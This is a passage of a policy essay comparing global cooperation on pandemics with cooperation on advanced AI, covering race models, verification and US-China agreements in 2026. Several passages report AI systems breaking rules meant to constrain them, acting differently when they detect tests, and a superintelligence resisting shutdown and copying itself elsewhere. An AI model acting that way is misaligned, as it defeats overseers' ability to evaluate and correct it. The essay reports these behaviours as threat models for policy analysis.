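Differences between the diseases are probably the biggest obstacle to a fair comparison. Ebola spreads mainly through direct contact with body fluids, while COVID-19 spread through the air, often from people without symptoms. Vaccine makers could produce H1N1 vaccine in their existing flu factories, but had to build much of their capacity for COVID-19 vaccines. The cases are also not independent, because governments remembered earlier epidemics. Canada's fear of export bans in 2009 gave it a reason to find suppliers early the next time.

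### How scholars weigh the theories

Drezner claims only that two trends "help explain" the weak cooperation of 2020: a slow shift towards a world dominated by the United States and China, and a turn in both countries towards more closed economies. His article is mainly about whether the pandemic would transform world politics, and he does not test the two trends against earlier epidemics.

The shift towards two dominant powers fits the earlier cases poorly. The smallpox campaign succeeded in a world more completely divided between two superpowers than the world of 2020, and rich countries hoarded flu vaccine in 2009, when the United States had no equal. The turn towards closed economies is a more promising explanation. Drezner argues that governments largely avoided protectionism after the financial crisis of 2008 because powerful companies that depended on foreign suppliers resisted it.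 By early 2020 populists had strengthened the groups that favoured economic nationalism, and the United States and China had raised many of the tariffs on each other's goods from single digits to roughly 25 percent. These changes may explain why economic diplomacy was worse in 2020 than in 2009, but they explain much less about vaccines, which governments kept for themselves in both years.

Other scholars have compared whole schools of thought. In *Realism and the Coronavirus Crisis* (April 2020), Kliem argued that realism was the best guide to how states were reacting. He and Rajesh Basrur later compared realism with the other main schools in *Covid-19 and International Cooperation* (2021). Realists expect states to look after themselves in a crisis. Liberal institutionalists expect countries that depend on one another to cooperate, especially if institutions provide information and make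 promises easier to trust. Constructivists think that states' interests depend on their ideas, including ideas about who belongs to their community.

Each school fits part of the record. Realism fits the hoarding, and liberal institutionalism fits the sharing of flu samples through the WHO's laboratories. Constructivism could explain why New Zealand included its Pacific neighbours in its vaccine purchases when most rich countries bought only for their own citizens. But such broad schools are hard to test, because a realist can explain even cooperation like the smallpox campaign, as a cheap way for each superpower to win influence.

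Duck of Minerva's *no, Realism cannot explain the international Covid-19 response* argues that people confuse realism with self-interest. As a formal theory, realism assumes that states are the actors that matter and that they put a narrow idea of security first, which leaves little room for public health. The H1N1 comparison supports this objection. In 2009, Australia put its own people ahead of Americans even though it was little worried about American military power.

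Welsh compares pandemics with other common threats, such as nuclear weapons and environmental damage, and reaches the most practical judgement of the three. She thinks past cooperation between rivals shows that competition between the United States and China does not rule out joint action on disease, although they may need informal talks first. She also thinks populism increasingly hinders cooperation. She concludes that the early warning system's main problems were political and that institutional design mattered less, since governments already had the information and the duty to act in February 2020. A new health council would probably face the same rivalries.

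Welsh does find a design fault in COVAX, whose 20 percent target left rich governments to negotiate their own contracts for the rest. She therefore supports permanent factories in several regions that could start production quickly. These would address the cause that best fits the comparison, because a government with plenty of vaccine has less to lose by sharing it. She also proposes insurance for countries that lose trade because they report an outbreak.

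### Causes that depend on one another

Studying causes one at a time can mislead if the effect of one depends on another. Suppose a leading power that is willing to help adds 40 doses per 100 people in poor countries when rich countries have vaccine to spare, and none when they are short. A study that covered both situations equally would find an average gain of 20, which is wrong for both. American policy in 2021 roughly fits this pattern. The new administration gave money early but shared doses in large numbers only once it had plenty.

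Rivalry may help cooperation in some circumstances and hinder it in others. It encouraged donations when the rivals had vaccine to spare, as in the smallpox campaign and later in 2021. When both sides were short of supplies and looking for someone to blame, as in early 2020, rivalry made it harder to agree even on the wording of a resolution.

The effect of a populist government depends in turn on its country's power, so Brazil's threat to leave the WHO mattered much less than the American withdrawal.

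The weakness of rules matters most when following them requires a large sacrifice. In 2009 governments sent virus samples to the WHO even though there was no penalty for refusing, because they gave up little by doing so and wanted a vaccine. Giving up scarce doses would have been a much larger sacrifice, and no rule required it. A stronger WHO would therefore make the most difference to vaccine sharing during a shortage, but rich governments would be least willing to give it power over their doses.

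## How does an AI threat differ from a pandemic as a cooperation problem?

People who warn that AI threatens every country usually have one of two dangers in mind. One is loss of control, in which an AI system far more capable than people pursues goals its makers never intended and nobody can stop it. The other is misuse that causes mass harm across borders, such as terrorists using an AI model to design a biological weapon. Like a new virus, either could start in one country and kill people in every country. A government that used AI to dominate its neighbours would also be dangerous, but it would gain from the harm, so that is a conflict between states rather than a common threat.

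The resemblance to a pandemic is loose, because the two differ in several ways that affect cooperation.

| | Pandemic | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the dangerous activity pay? | Hardly ever | Yes, in money and military power |
| Who has to hold back or help? | Nearly every country | A few states at first, perhaps many later |
| What do private firms do? | Make the remedies | Build the dangerous systems, and many of the safeguards |
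| Can others check compliance? | Partly, since outbreaks are hard to hide for long | Partly, for projects that need thousands of chips |
| Can people see the harm beforehand? | Yes, in the first countries affected | Only in tests and smaller incidents |
| Can the world recover? | Yes, at great cost | Probably from misuse, perhaps never from loss of control |
| Do experts agree on the danger? | Largely, within a few months | No |

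### A danger that people want to build

Hardly anyone gained from spreading COVID-19. Governments that let it spread were usually trying to avoid the burden of stopping it. With AI, the work that creates the danger also produces the benefits. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites an estimate that AI could be worth $17–26 trillion a year worldwide. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks.

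The military stakes are also much higher than they were for vaccines, which could add only a little to a rival's power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so destroy its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. But a government might still rush to build one for fear that its rival would build one first.

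### Few states and powerful companies

Stopping a virus took effort from nearly all of the WHO's 194 members, whereas only a handful of states would have to restrain the most advanced AI, at least at first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models just two, because so few countries have the necessary computing power and talent. States can reassure one another more easily when each needs confidence in one rival instead of 193 partners. The number of states that need to cooperate will probably grow as chips improve and methods spread. It is already larger for preventing misuse, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for download.

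In 2020 companies made the remedies and governments paid for them, whereas AI companies build the systems that create the danger. A government therefore has to restrain its own companies before it can promise anything to another government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that American lobbyists fought strict safety rules by arguing that such rules would cost the country its lead over China. China's government also retreated from stricter proposals amid worries about falling behind.

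Companies do not always oppose restraint. *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (Atlantic Council, 2026) assessed new commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies made in September 2026. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors, much as its government may fall behind a rival abroad.

### Harm that nobody has seen yet

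By the end of January 2020, anyone could see what the virus had done to Wuhan's hospitals. No AI system has yet escaped human control and caused a catastrophe, so governments have to judge the threat from forecasts, tests and smaller incidents. Rendall and colleagues cite cases from 2026 in which AI systems knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them. Tests can mislead because the most advanced systems can often detect them and sometimes behave differently during them.

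A country that reacted late to COVID-19 could still lock down, buy vaccines and do better in the next wave. The world could probably recover from one attack that AI made possible, but it might never regain control of a superintelligence. As Rendall and colleagues explain, such a system would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, whatever its goals, and it could copy itself to other computers. Permanent harm makes cooperation more valuable, but it also leaves governments unable to learn from the failure or punish a partner for breaking its word.

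Experts disagreed about masks and about how COVID-19 spread, but few doubted for long that it was dangerous. AI researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 of them, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as a permanent loss of human control.

### When does it pay to race?

These estimates determine which kind of problem governments face. Suppose two states can each hold back or race to build advanced AI. If both hold back, each gets 3 from slower and safer progress. A state that races alone gets 6, unless a catastrophe strikes, in which case each state loses 20. If the chance of catastrophe is p, a lone racer can expect 6(1 − p) − 20p. That is more than the 3 it would get by holding back only if p is below 3/26, or about 11.5 percent.

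The result also depends on what states get when both race and when one falls behind. Assume that without a catastrophe, two racing states get 2 each, because they spend heavily and neither gains a lead, while a state that holds back as the other races gets 0. Assume also that p is the same whether one state races or both do. The table shows a state's average payoffs.

| Chance of catastrophe | Both hold back | It races alone | It falls behind | Both race | How likely the other must be to hold back before it is worth doing the same |
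|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 4.7 | −1 | 0.9 | No likelihood is enough |
| 12% | 3 | 2.9 | −2.4 | −0.6 | More than 94% |
| 20% | 3 | 0.8 | −4 | −2.4 | More than 42% |
| 30% | 3 | −1.8 | −6 | −4.6 | More than 23% |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the danger is below 11.5 percent and an assurance game when it is higher. Just above that threshold, a state will hold back only if it is almost certain that its rival will too. Greater danger makes cooperation easier because a state loses more by racing against a rival that would have held back.

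Both governments will hold back only if both believe in the danger. Suppose A puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and B puts it at 20 percent. A races whatever B does. B would much rather that both held back, but if it expects A to race, its payoff is −2.4 for racing and −4 for falling behind. In that case B races too, even though it expects the race to end badly.

Fear of catastrophe does not stop B from racing, because B would lose 20 in a catastrophe whether or not it raced. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses this point to explain why AI differs from a nuclear standoff. A government that refrains from a nuclear strike makes war less likely, so fear of war deters it from striking. In the paper's model, a government that waits does not make an AI catastrophe less likely, so even the prospect of a terrible disaster does not deter it from racing.

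That conclusion assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that a second racer raised the chance of catastrophe by half, say from 20 to 30 percent. Then, if the chance with one racer were above about 15 percent, each state in the example should hold back whatever the other did. Competition probably adds some danger, since it leaves each side less time for safety work.

### What other models find

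Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND reach a similar result with a model in which both countries see the same risks. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and rushing alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 percent. Rushing then gains the country 2.4 on average, which is 30 percent of the difference in value between first and second place. If the harm to each country from a rushed AGI would be less than 2.4, they face a prisoner's dilemma. If it would be more, they can cooperate, provided each expects the other to.

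Countries often find it easier to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they face it repeatedly, but in AI development the repetition ends when somebody builds AGI. Abraham and colleagues find that repetition helps most when AGI still seems far off and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. If governments expect AGI within a few years, they have less future cooperation to lose by cheating.

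Some writers think the danger would have to be enormous before restraint made sense. Hunter Ash, for example, put the required chance of doom "well north of 50%". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, replies that the threshold depends on how bad doom would be compared with how good winning would be. The threshold is 50 percent if the two are equal, 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad. A reader objected that some leaders might value winning far more highly, for example because they hoped superintelligence would let them live much longer.

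Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner has raced, and ask how bad a catastrophe must be for states to pause. For two equally capable rivals in a winner-takes-all contest over fairly predictable technology, their formulas imply that both race if the harm from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it trusts the other to, and above 8.9 times each pauses regardless. When one state is well ahead, it may be willing to pause while the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

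These thresholds come from invented payoffs, so we cannot use them to determine which game the United States and China are playing. They do show that calling AI an arms race is a claim about beliefs as well as technology. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that the beliefs usually given as reasons to race are also reasons for fear. AI could give one country a decisive military lead only if it improved extremely fast, which is also when its makers would be most likely to lose control of it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that including risks that build up over time in a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

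### Could each side check on the other?

In an assurance game, each government needs good evidence about what the other is doing. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each government would still need to know whether the other had applied them.

AI is harder to count than missiles, because code is easy to copy and hide. But training the most advanced systems takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, which is much harder to conceal. Baker and colleagues therefore concentrate on large data centres. Inspectors would have to confirm that each known data centre was doing what its owner declared, and that no country had a secret one. The researchers describe six ways to gather evidence.

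| Source of evidence | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Security features record what a chip has been doing | Needs research, and some chips might need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined read the data passing between chips | Needs research, but could fit existing chips |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use to see whether it matches the declared work | Needs research and separate trusted computers |
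| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Nearly ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready |
| Intelligence agencies | Each country spies on the other | Already in use, but hard to share as proof |

If the methods are independent, none of them has to be very good. If each had a 40 percent chance of catching a violation, the three that rely on people would catch it 78 percent of the time, and all six would catch it 95 percent of the time. In practice, a government determined to cheat might defeat several at once, for example by using a small and loyal staff. Baker and colleagues expect people to find ways around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. They also note that inspectors can confirm that a country has followed a rule, but not that the rule makes AI safe.

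Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about the near future because inspectors who can enter data centres often don't need the missing technology. But Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose military secrets. An AI data centre might also hold a company's most valuable code. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine what the two countries could verify together and the limits of that verification.

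Even a good inspection system might become inadequate over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. At first, the second country would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because its researchers learn a lot from the leader's advances and would have fewer to copy as they drew closer. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. By the 24th month, the second country could cheat and catch up in less than six months, which leaves the leader much less time to notice and respond. Inspections then have to become more intensive and expensive, until they cost more than the agreement is worth.

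In Gan's main example, an agreement to pause can last about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, and a verified commitment by both sides to do more safety research extends it to about 26. A well-known proposal for a pause between the United States and China would last five years, so neither measure would be enough by itself. The figures, which Gan calls illustrative, assume that a full-speed race has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The mechanism is more convincing than the dates, and it suggests that an agreement to pause should also limit the number of new chips. Gan's costs also leave out the military secrets that inspections might reveal, which could make an agreement end sooner.

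### Was COVID-19 a rehearsal?

Some AI researchers saw the pandemic as a preview of how governments would handle AI. Krakovna (2020), in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, considered a future in which AI transforms the world over several years instead of suddenly. Gradual change should allow governments to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that the problem is serious.

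Governments had all three opportunities with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. They did not adapt the lessons of SARS to a virus that behaved differently, and most Western countries did not use their month or more of warning to stock up on masks or expand testing. In March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as no worse than flu. Krakovna concluded that unless institutions improved, gradual progress in AI might not be much safer than a sudden leap.

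One reader argued that most governments acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if they had years to respond to AI. The reader added that engineers could study failures in weaker AI systems and prevent them in stronger ones, while nobody can prevent every new disease. Krakovna answered that the mask shortage had been predictable, and that safer laboratories and less contact with wild animals could prevent some pandemics. Another reader expected AI risk to become a partisan issue and some people to side with dangerous systems.

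This exchange is mainly about whether governments would take a danger seriously, but cooperation requires more than that. Germany kept its masks in March 2020 because it took the virus seriously. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued similarly about AI in 2024. If the American and Chinese governments took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, they would also realise that economic and military dominance was at stake, and a treaty would be very unstable. Better warnings could therefore make governments race harder, unless they were convinced of AI's danger as well as its power.

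In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) expected limits on AI to be far harder to win than limits on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, because so much money depends on AI. He had urged colleagues to campaign for limits on this research as practice for AI. The research had little commercial support and the pandemic had just killed millions of people, yet he thought the campaign had achieved "approximately nothing".

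Critics replied to Soares that governments had acted forcefully on other threats. Governments spent heavily to fix the Y2K bug before it could do much damage, and the United States helped secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. The slow spread of nuclear weapons is probably a better answer, since many governments had strong reasons to want them. But the United States and the Soviet Union were mostly stopping other countries from getting the bomb while keeping their own. An agreement on AI would require the leading states to restrain themselves.

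### Would a disaster bring governments together?

Earlier disasters suggest that fear is not enough to make governments cooperate. Many people who work on AI policy nevertheless expect governments to cooperate after a "warning shot", an AI accident serious enough to frighten them but not to destroy them.

| Event | Did harm cross borders? | Was the cause clear? | What was already in place? | International result |
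|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Hardly | Yes | A UN nuclear agency | No new treaty |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Increasingly | A UN forum, and substitutes for the harmful chemicals | A binding treaty in 1987 |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Yes | Yes | The same nuclear agency, with lawyers and experts | Two conventions within five months |
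| COVID-19 | Yes | No, its origin is disputed | The WHO and the International Health Regulations | A treaty in 2025, not yet in force |

After Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could bring Cold War enemies together quickly because the Soviet Union was already a member and both sides trusted its experts. The ozone treaty also depended on years of preparation. Scientists had warned of the problem in 1974, and chemical companies resisted until they had substitutes to sell. These are only a few famous cases, and they differed in other ways. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a voluntary plan, even though the IAEA was better established by then.

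An AI disaster might well cross borders, but its cause would probably be harder to prove than the source of a radioactive cloud. Investigators might have to decide whether the fault lay with the model, the company that sold it or someone who had tampered with it, and each government would have a reason to prefer a foreign culprit. No AI organisation yet has the technical staff, legal experience and decades of contact with rival governments that the IAEA had in 1986.

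The Chernobyl conventions also required much less of governments than an AI agreement would. Governments had to report accidents and set up ways to help one another, but no country had to close a reactor. They might agree just as quickly to report AI accidents. An agreement to stop building more powerful systems would be more like the ozone treaty, but AI has no substitute that offers the same profits and military power without the danger.

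## Which explanations predict the same failure for AI?

Each explanation for the weak response to COVID-19 depends on a condition under which governments fail to cooperate, such as an unwilling leading power. If the same condition holds for AI, the explanation predicts a similar failure. These predictions are untested because the world has had no AI catastrophe.

Cooperation on AI would fail if the governments whose companies build the most dangerous systems did not change their plans for one another's sake, even though they would all be safer if they did. The United States and China have begun to cooperate, but so far only in ways that require them to give up little.

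### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 President Xi visited Washington, and the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's name for AI. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

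Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi made a similar agreement in 2024, but it covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

It is unclear how much of this is cooperation in Keohane's sense. Neither government had said it planned to let AI start a war, so the promise may not have changed anyone's plans. The incident channel could require more, because a government might have to tell its rival about an accident it would rather hide. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the two governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would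 happen after an alert.

Neither the US nor China has agreed to limit the AI it builds. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies can rent. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the improvement in relations.

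### An able leader that is unwilling

Hegemonic stability theory predicts failure if no state is both able and willing to lead. The United States is able, because it has most of the leading AI companies and can restrict the chips that others need. But its government does not want strict rules. In Shenzhen, Trump said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but the United States would not let regulation stifle the technology, according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

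His administration has done more at home. In June he ordered officials to design a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is also voluntary and applies to American companies. Neither measure includes any request to other governments. A leading power in Kindleberger's sense would offer to restrain its own companies and press other countries to restrain theirs.

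Britain is willing to lead but much less able. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). He presents Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). But Britain is also building an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, *'Rise to this moment'*, 2026), so China may doubt that claim.

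Kindleberger's summary of 1929, that Britain couldn't lead and the United States wouldn't, fits 2026 fairly well. Burnham's government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain might persuade other countries more easily if it had already regulated its own AI companies, but it has few leading ones, and its best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

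Burnham may have to settle for a "coalition of the willing", the phrase that Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, uses for his plan. Willing governments funded COVAX in 2020 without American help, because any country's money would do. But if Britain and twenty other countries hold back on AI, their restraint cannot replace that of the US and China, whose companies can still build the most dangerous systems.

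The states that matter are therefore the few with leading AI. At present these are mainly the United States and China, which together outspend the rest of the world, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute Chatham House. By Keohane's reasoning about small groups, these states could cooperate without a single leader, because each can make its restraint depend on the other's.

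But Snidal found that relative gains matter most between two states, so the rivalry between the United States and China is harder to overcome than it would be in a larger group.

### Why rivalry should matter more than it did for vaccines

The relative-gains explanation predicts that cooperation will fail if a rival could turn its share of the benefits into power. A rival could do this much more easily with AI than with masks or vaccines.

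Of all the conditions, this one holds most clearly for AI, and both President Trump and Treasury Secretary Bessent talk about AI in these terms. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes Trump saying in July 2026 that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve that lead.

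But a government that worries about relative gains won't necessarily refuse every deal. Suppose a limit on new AI systems would be worth 5 to each country in added safety, but would also let China catch up a little, which shifts 3 from the United States to China. The United States would gain 2 and China 8, a gap of 6. Under Grieco's formula, an American government that subtracts half the gap from its own gain values the deal at −1 and refuses. Suppose instead that the two countries exchange methods for testing whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon. If this is worth 5 to each and leaves the American lead unchanged, neither has a reason to refuse, however much it fears the other.

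The agreements so far fit this pattern. The two governments have agreed to talk, send alerts and keep humans in charge of military operations, all of which hardly affect who is ahead. They have not agreed on chip sales or limits on training, which do affect it. None of the other explanations predicts this split so directly.

Unwillingness to make sacrifices could explain it too, because everything the two governments have agreed to requires them to give up little. One way to distinguish this from concern about relative gains would be to propose that both countries delay every new model by three months for testing. Both would sacrifice a lot, but the gap between them would stay roughly the same. If each could check on the other, governments worried mainly about relative gains might accept, while governments that simply disliked the sacrifice would refuse.

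Checking compliance would be difficult, however. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its companies' models and training methods. Inspectors might take home what they learned, so even an agreement that both countries wanted could help one of them catch up.

### Populism, and a foreign company to blame

The populism explanation predicts that cooperation on AI will fail if a government whose participation is essential distrusts experts and refuses to give international bodies any authority. The United States has a populist president again, and he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

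Reports of Trump's Shenzhen speech differ on a key word. Prokerala quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation (*Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, 2026). The difference matters because objecting to globalists is typical of populists, whereas politicians of many kinds object to strict regulation.

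Populists often prefer direct deals with other leaders to working through international bodies, so Trump's agreements with Xi are consistent with the populist explanation. The agreements suggest that a populist government can cooperate with a rival if no outside body gets power over it.

Governments that scholars rarely call populist have also been reluctant to restrain AI. France and Germany lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act because they feared losing business to competitors, and Wilkinson and colleagues describe the binding limits in Biden's 2023 order on AI as minimal. So replacing Trump might make the United States friendlier to international bodies but not much more willing to slow its companies down.

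Blame would probably matter most after an accident. If criminals modified a Chinese company's downloadable model and used it to shut down hospital computers across the United States, American politicians could blame the company, and China's government for failing to control it. China could answer that the criminals had removed the safeguards and that the hospitals had neglected their own security. If criminals used an American model against Chinese hospitals in the same way, each government would probably make the arguments the other had made.

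An identifiable company is easier to blame than a virus of disputed origin. American officials also already describe some Chinese models as dangerous, and could easily repeat that warning.

Fear of blame could keep governments from using the incident channel when it is needed. A government that sends an alert identifies its own company as the source, and other countries might respond by banning the company's products, as they barred travellers from South Africa after it reported Omicron. Governments could promise in advance not to punish a country for a prompt warning. But the United States and China have not said what would happen after an alert, so an official deciding whether to send one would have to guess.

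### Rules for companies but not for governments

The institutional explanation predicts failure if no international body can make governments share information or verify what they share. International institutions for AI are even weaker than the WHO was in 2020. The International Health Regulations at least obliged a government to report a serious outbreak within 24 hours of assessing it, whereas no global body can demand a similar report about an AI accident.

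In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and summarise the research each year without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments, companies and others, and the UN scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can inspect a laboratory or punish a government. In February 2026 only the United States and one other country voted against appointing the panel's members.

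The panel could still be useful, because a trusted estimate of the danger could change a government's decision. In the previous section's example, a government that thought the danger was small raced no matter what its rival did. But populist leaders may dismiss the panel as they dismissed the WHO.

Companies have stricter reporting duties than governments. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York gives them about 72 hours to do so, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. But these laws only require companies to inform American officials, who have no duty to tell anyone in Beijing about a dangerous failure.

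Public bodies also have little money to investigate such failures themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, began in 2023 with £100 million for two years. Wilkinson and colleagues say major AI companies spend more than that in a week.

As with the WHO, these bodies are weak partly because governments want them to be. Cooperation may not require a strong institution. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit some of their nuclear missiles, and each checked on the other mainly with its own satellites. If the United States and China limited AI in a similar way, the weakness of these institutions would matter much less. However, such an agreement would be harder to verify, because satellites can't show what a data centre is computing.

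### When the danger is at home

In 2021, rich governments kept vaccines largely because sending doses abroad meant their own people had to wait longer. By contrast, an American laboratory that publishes a way to keep an AI system under control can still use the method itself. A country developing AI also has to worry about harm to its own people. Shortage at home, the explanation that best fits the earlier epidemics, therefore predicts less trouble sharing AI safety research than sharing vaccines.

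Self-interest still would not make governments careful enough. Suppose a new system would bring its own country benefits worth 10, while a disaster would cause losses of 500 there and 5,000 in the rest of the world. A government that counts only its own country's losses would go ahead if the chance of disaster were below 2 percent. If it counted everyone's losses, it would go ahead only below about 0.2 percent. Between those two figures, the government would go ahead even though the expected losses worldwide exceed the benefits.

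If the chance of disaster is above 2 percent, the government should stop without any agreement, at least if no rival would build the system anyway. Keohane would call that harmony. But a government will stop for this reason only if it believes in the danger. Burnham said in November that AI capable of improving itself "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If Trump thinks the chance of disaster is close to zero, he would go ahead by the same calculation.

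Defenses against an AI threat could also be scarce. A country attacked by hackers using AI may need the best AI models to defend itself, and those models run on a limited supply of chips. The US government might then reserve the models for American hospitals and power stations, as it reserved vaccines in early 2021.

Foreigners have already had some reason to worry about losing access. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, reports a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States after the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, a model made by the American company Anthropic. A government can restrict a model to keep a dangerous tool away from attackers rather than to hoard it, but the difference may be hard to tell from abroad.

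### Could a binding agreement come before a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues think that binding coordination on many aspects of AI is "close to impossible" at present, for several reasons. The United States can regulate its companies by itself, so it has no incentive to accept limits by treaty. China will not open its models to inspectors. Smaller powers want access to AI more than they want rules for it. Governments also know much less about the most advanced systems than the companies do.

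They conclude that rapid progress may be possible only after a crisis has made inaction too damaging, and want governments to prepare for one by drafting treaties, giving national AI safety institutes emergency powers, and developing ways to shut down a dangerous model. Their main examples are the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19, which they treat as a cautionary tale. They chose these cases because the responses differed, so they show that a crisis can lead to new rules but not how often it does.

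Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, is more hopeful. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, he argues that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe, and that this shared instinct for survival may bring rivals together even if formal regulation is out of reach. He supports a proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, under which states would agree on what counts as an extreme risk, on minimum safeguards and on how to respond together. He lists the ozone hole, nuclear proliferation and infectious disease as threats that states have tackled despite their differences, though COVID-19 makes the last example less convincing.

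The centre's July article finds that the major powers share four worries: cyberattacks on vital systems, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. Their rules are also becoming more alike. South Korea and China both use roughly 10²⁶ training calculations as a reference point for the most advanced systems, and a draft American bill would set a comparable threshold. Several governments and companies have rules or plans for testing models before release.

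Similar rules would make an agreement easier to write, but they are not evidence of cooperation. Governments can adopt the same threshold for their own reasons, much as they copied one another's lockdowns in 2020. The article also calls uncontrollable AI the most debated of the four dangers, and addressing it would probably require the leading states to give up the most.

Greminger asks for much less than the binding agreements that Wilkinson and colleagues doubt, so the two sides are closer than they seem. The dialogue and incident channel came after the Chatham House report, but neither is enforceable, so they do not refute it. The two sides still disagree about whether small steps can lead to larger ones without a disaster.

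*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the US and China should get into the habit of talking before anything goes wrong. The Cold War gives this approach some support, since the hotline between the US and the Soviet Union opened in 1963 and the first limits on nuclear missiles followed nine years later. But the two governments set up the hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had nearly led to nuclear war, which is closer to what Chatham House would expect.

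### What would prove each explanation wrong?

Most of the conditions hold in December 2026, as they did in 2020, so if governments fail to limit dangerous AI, nearly every explanation will seem right. We would learn more if they succeeded, and from the details of what they agree to and refuse. The table lists what each explanation predicts for the next few years and what would count against it.

| Explanation | Prediction | What would count against it |
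|---|---|---|
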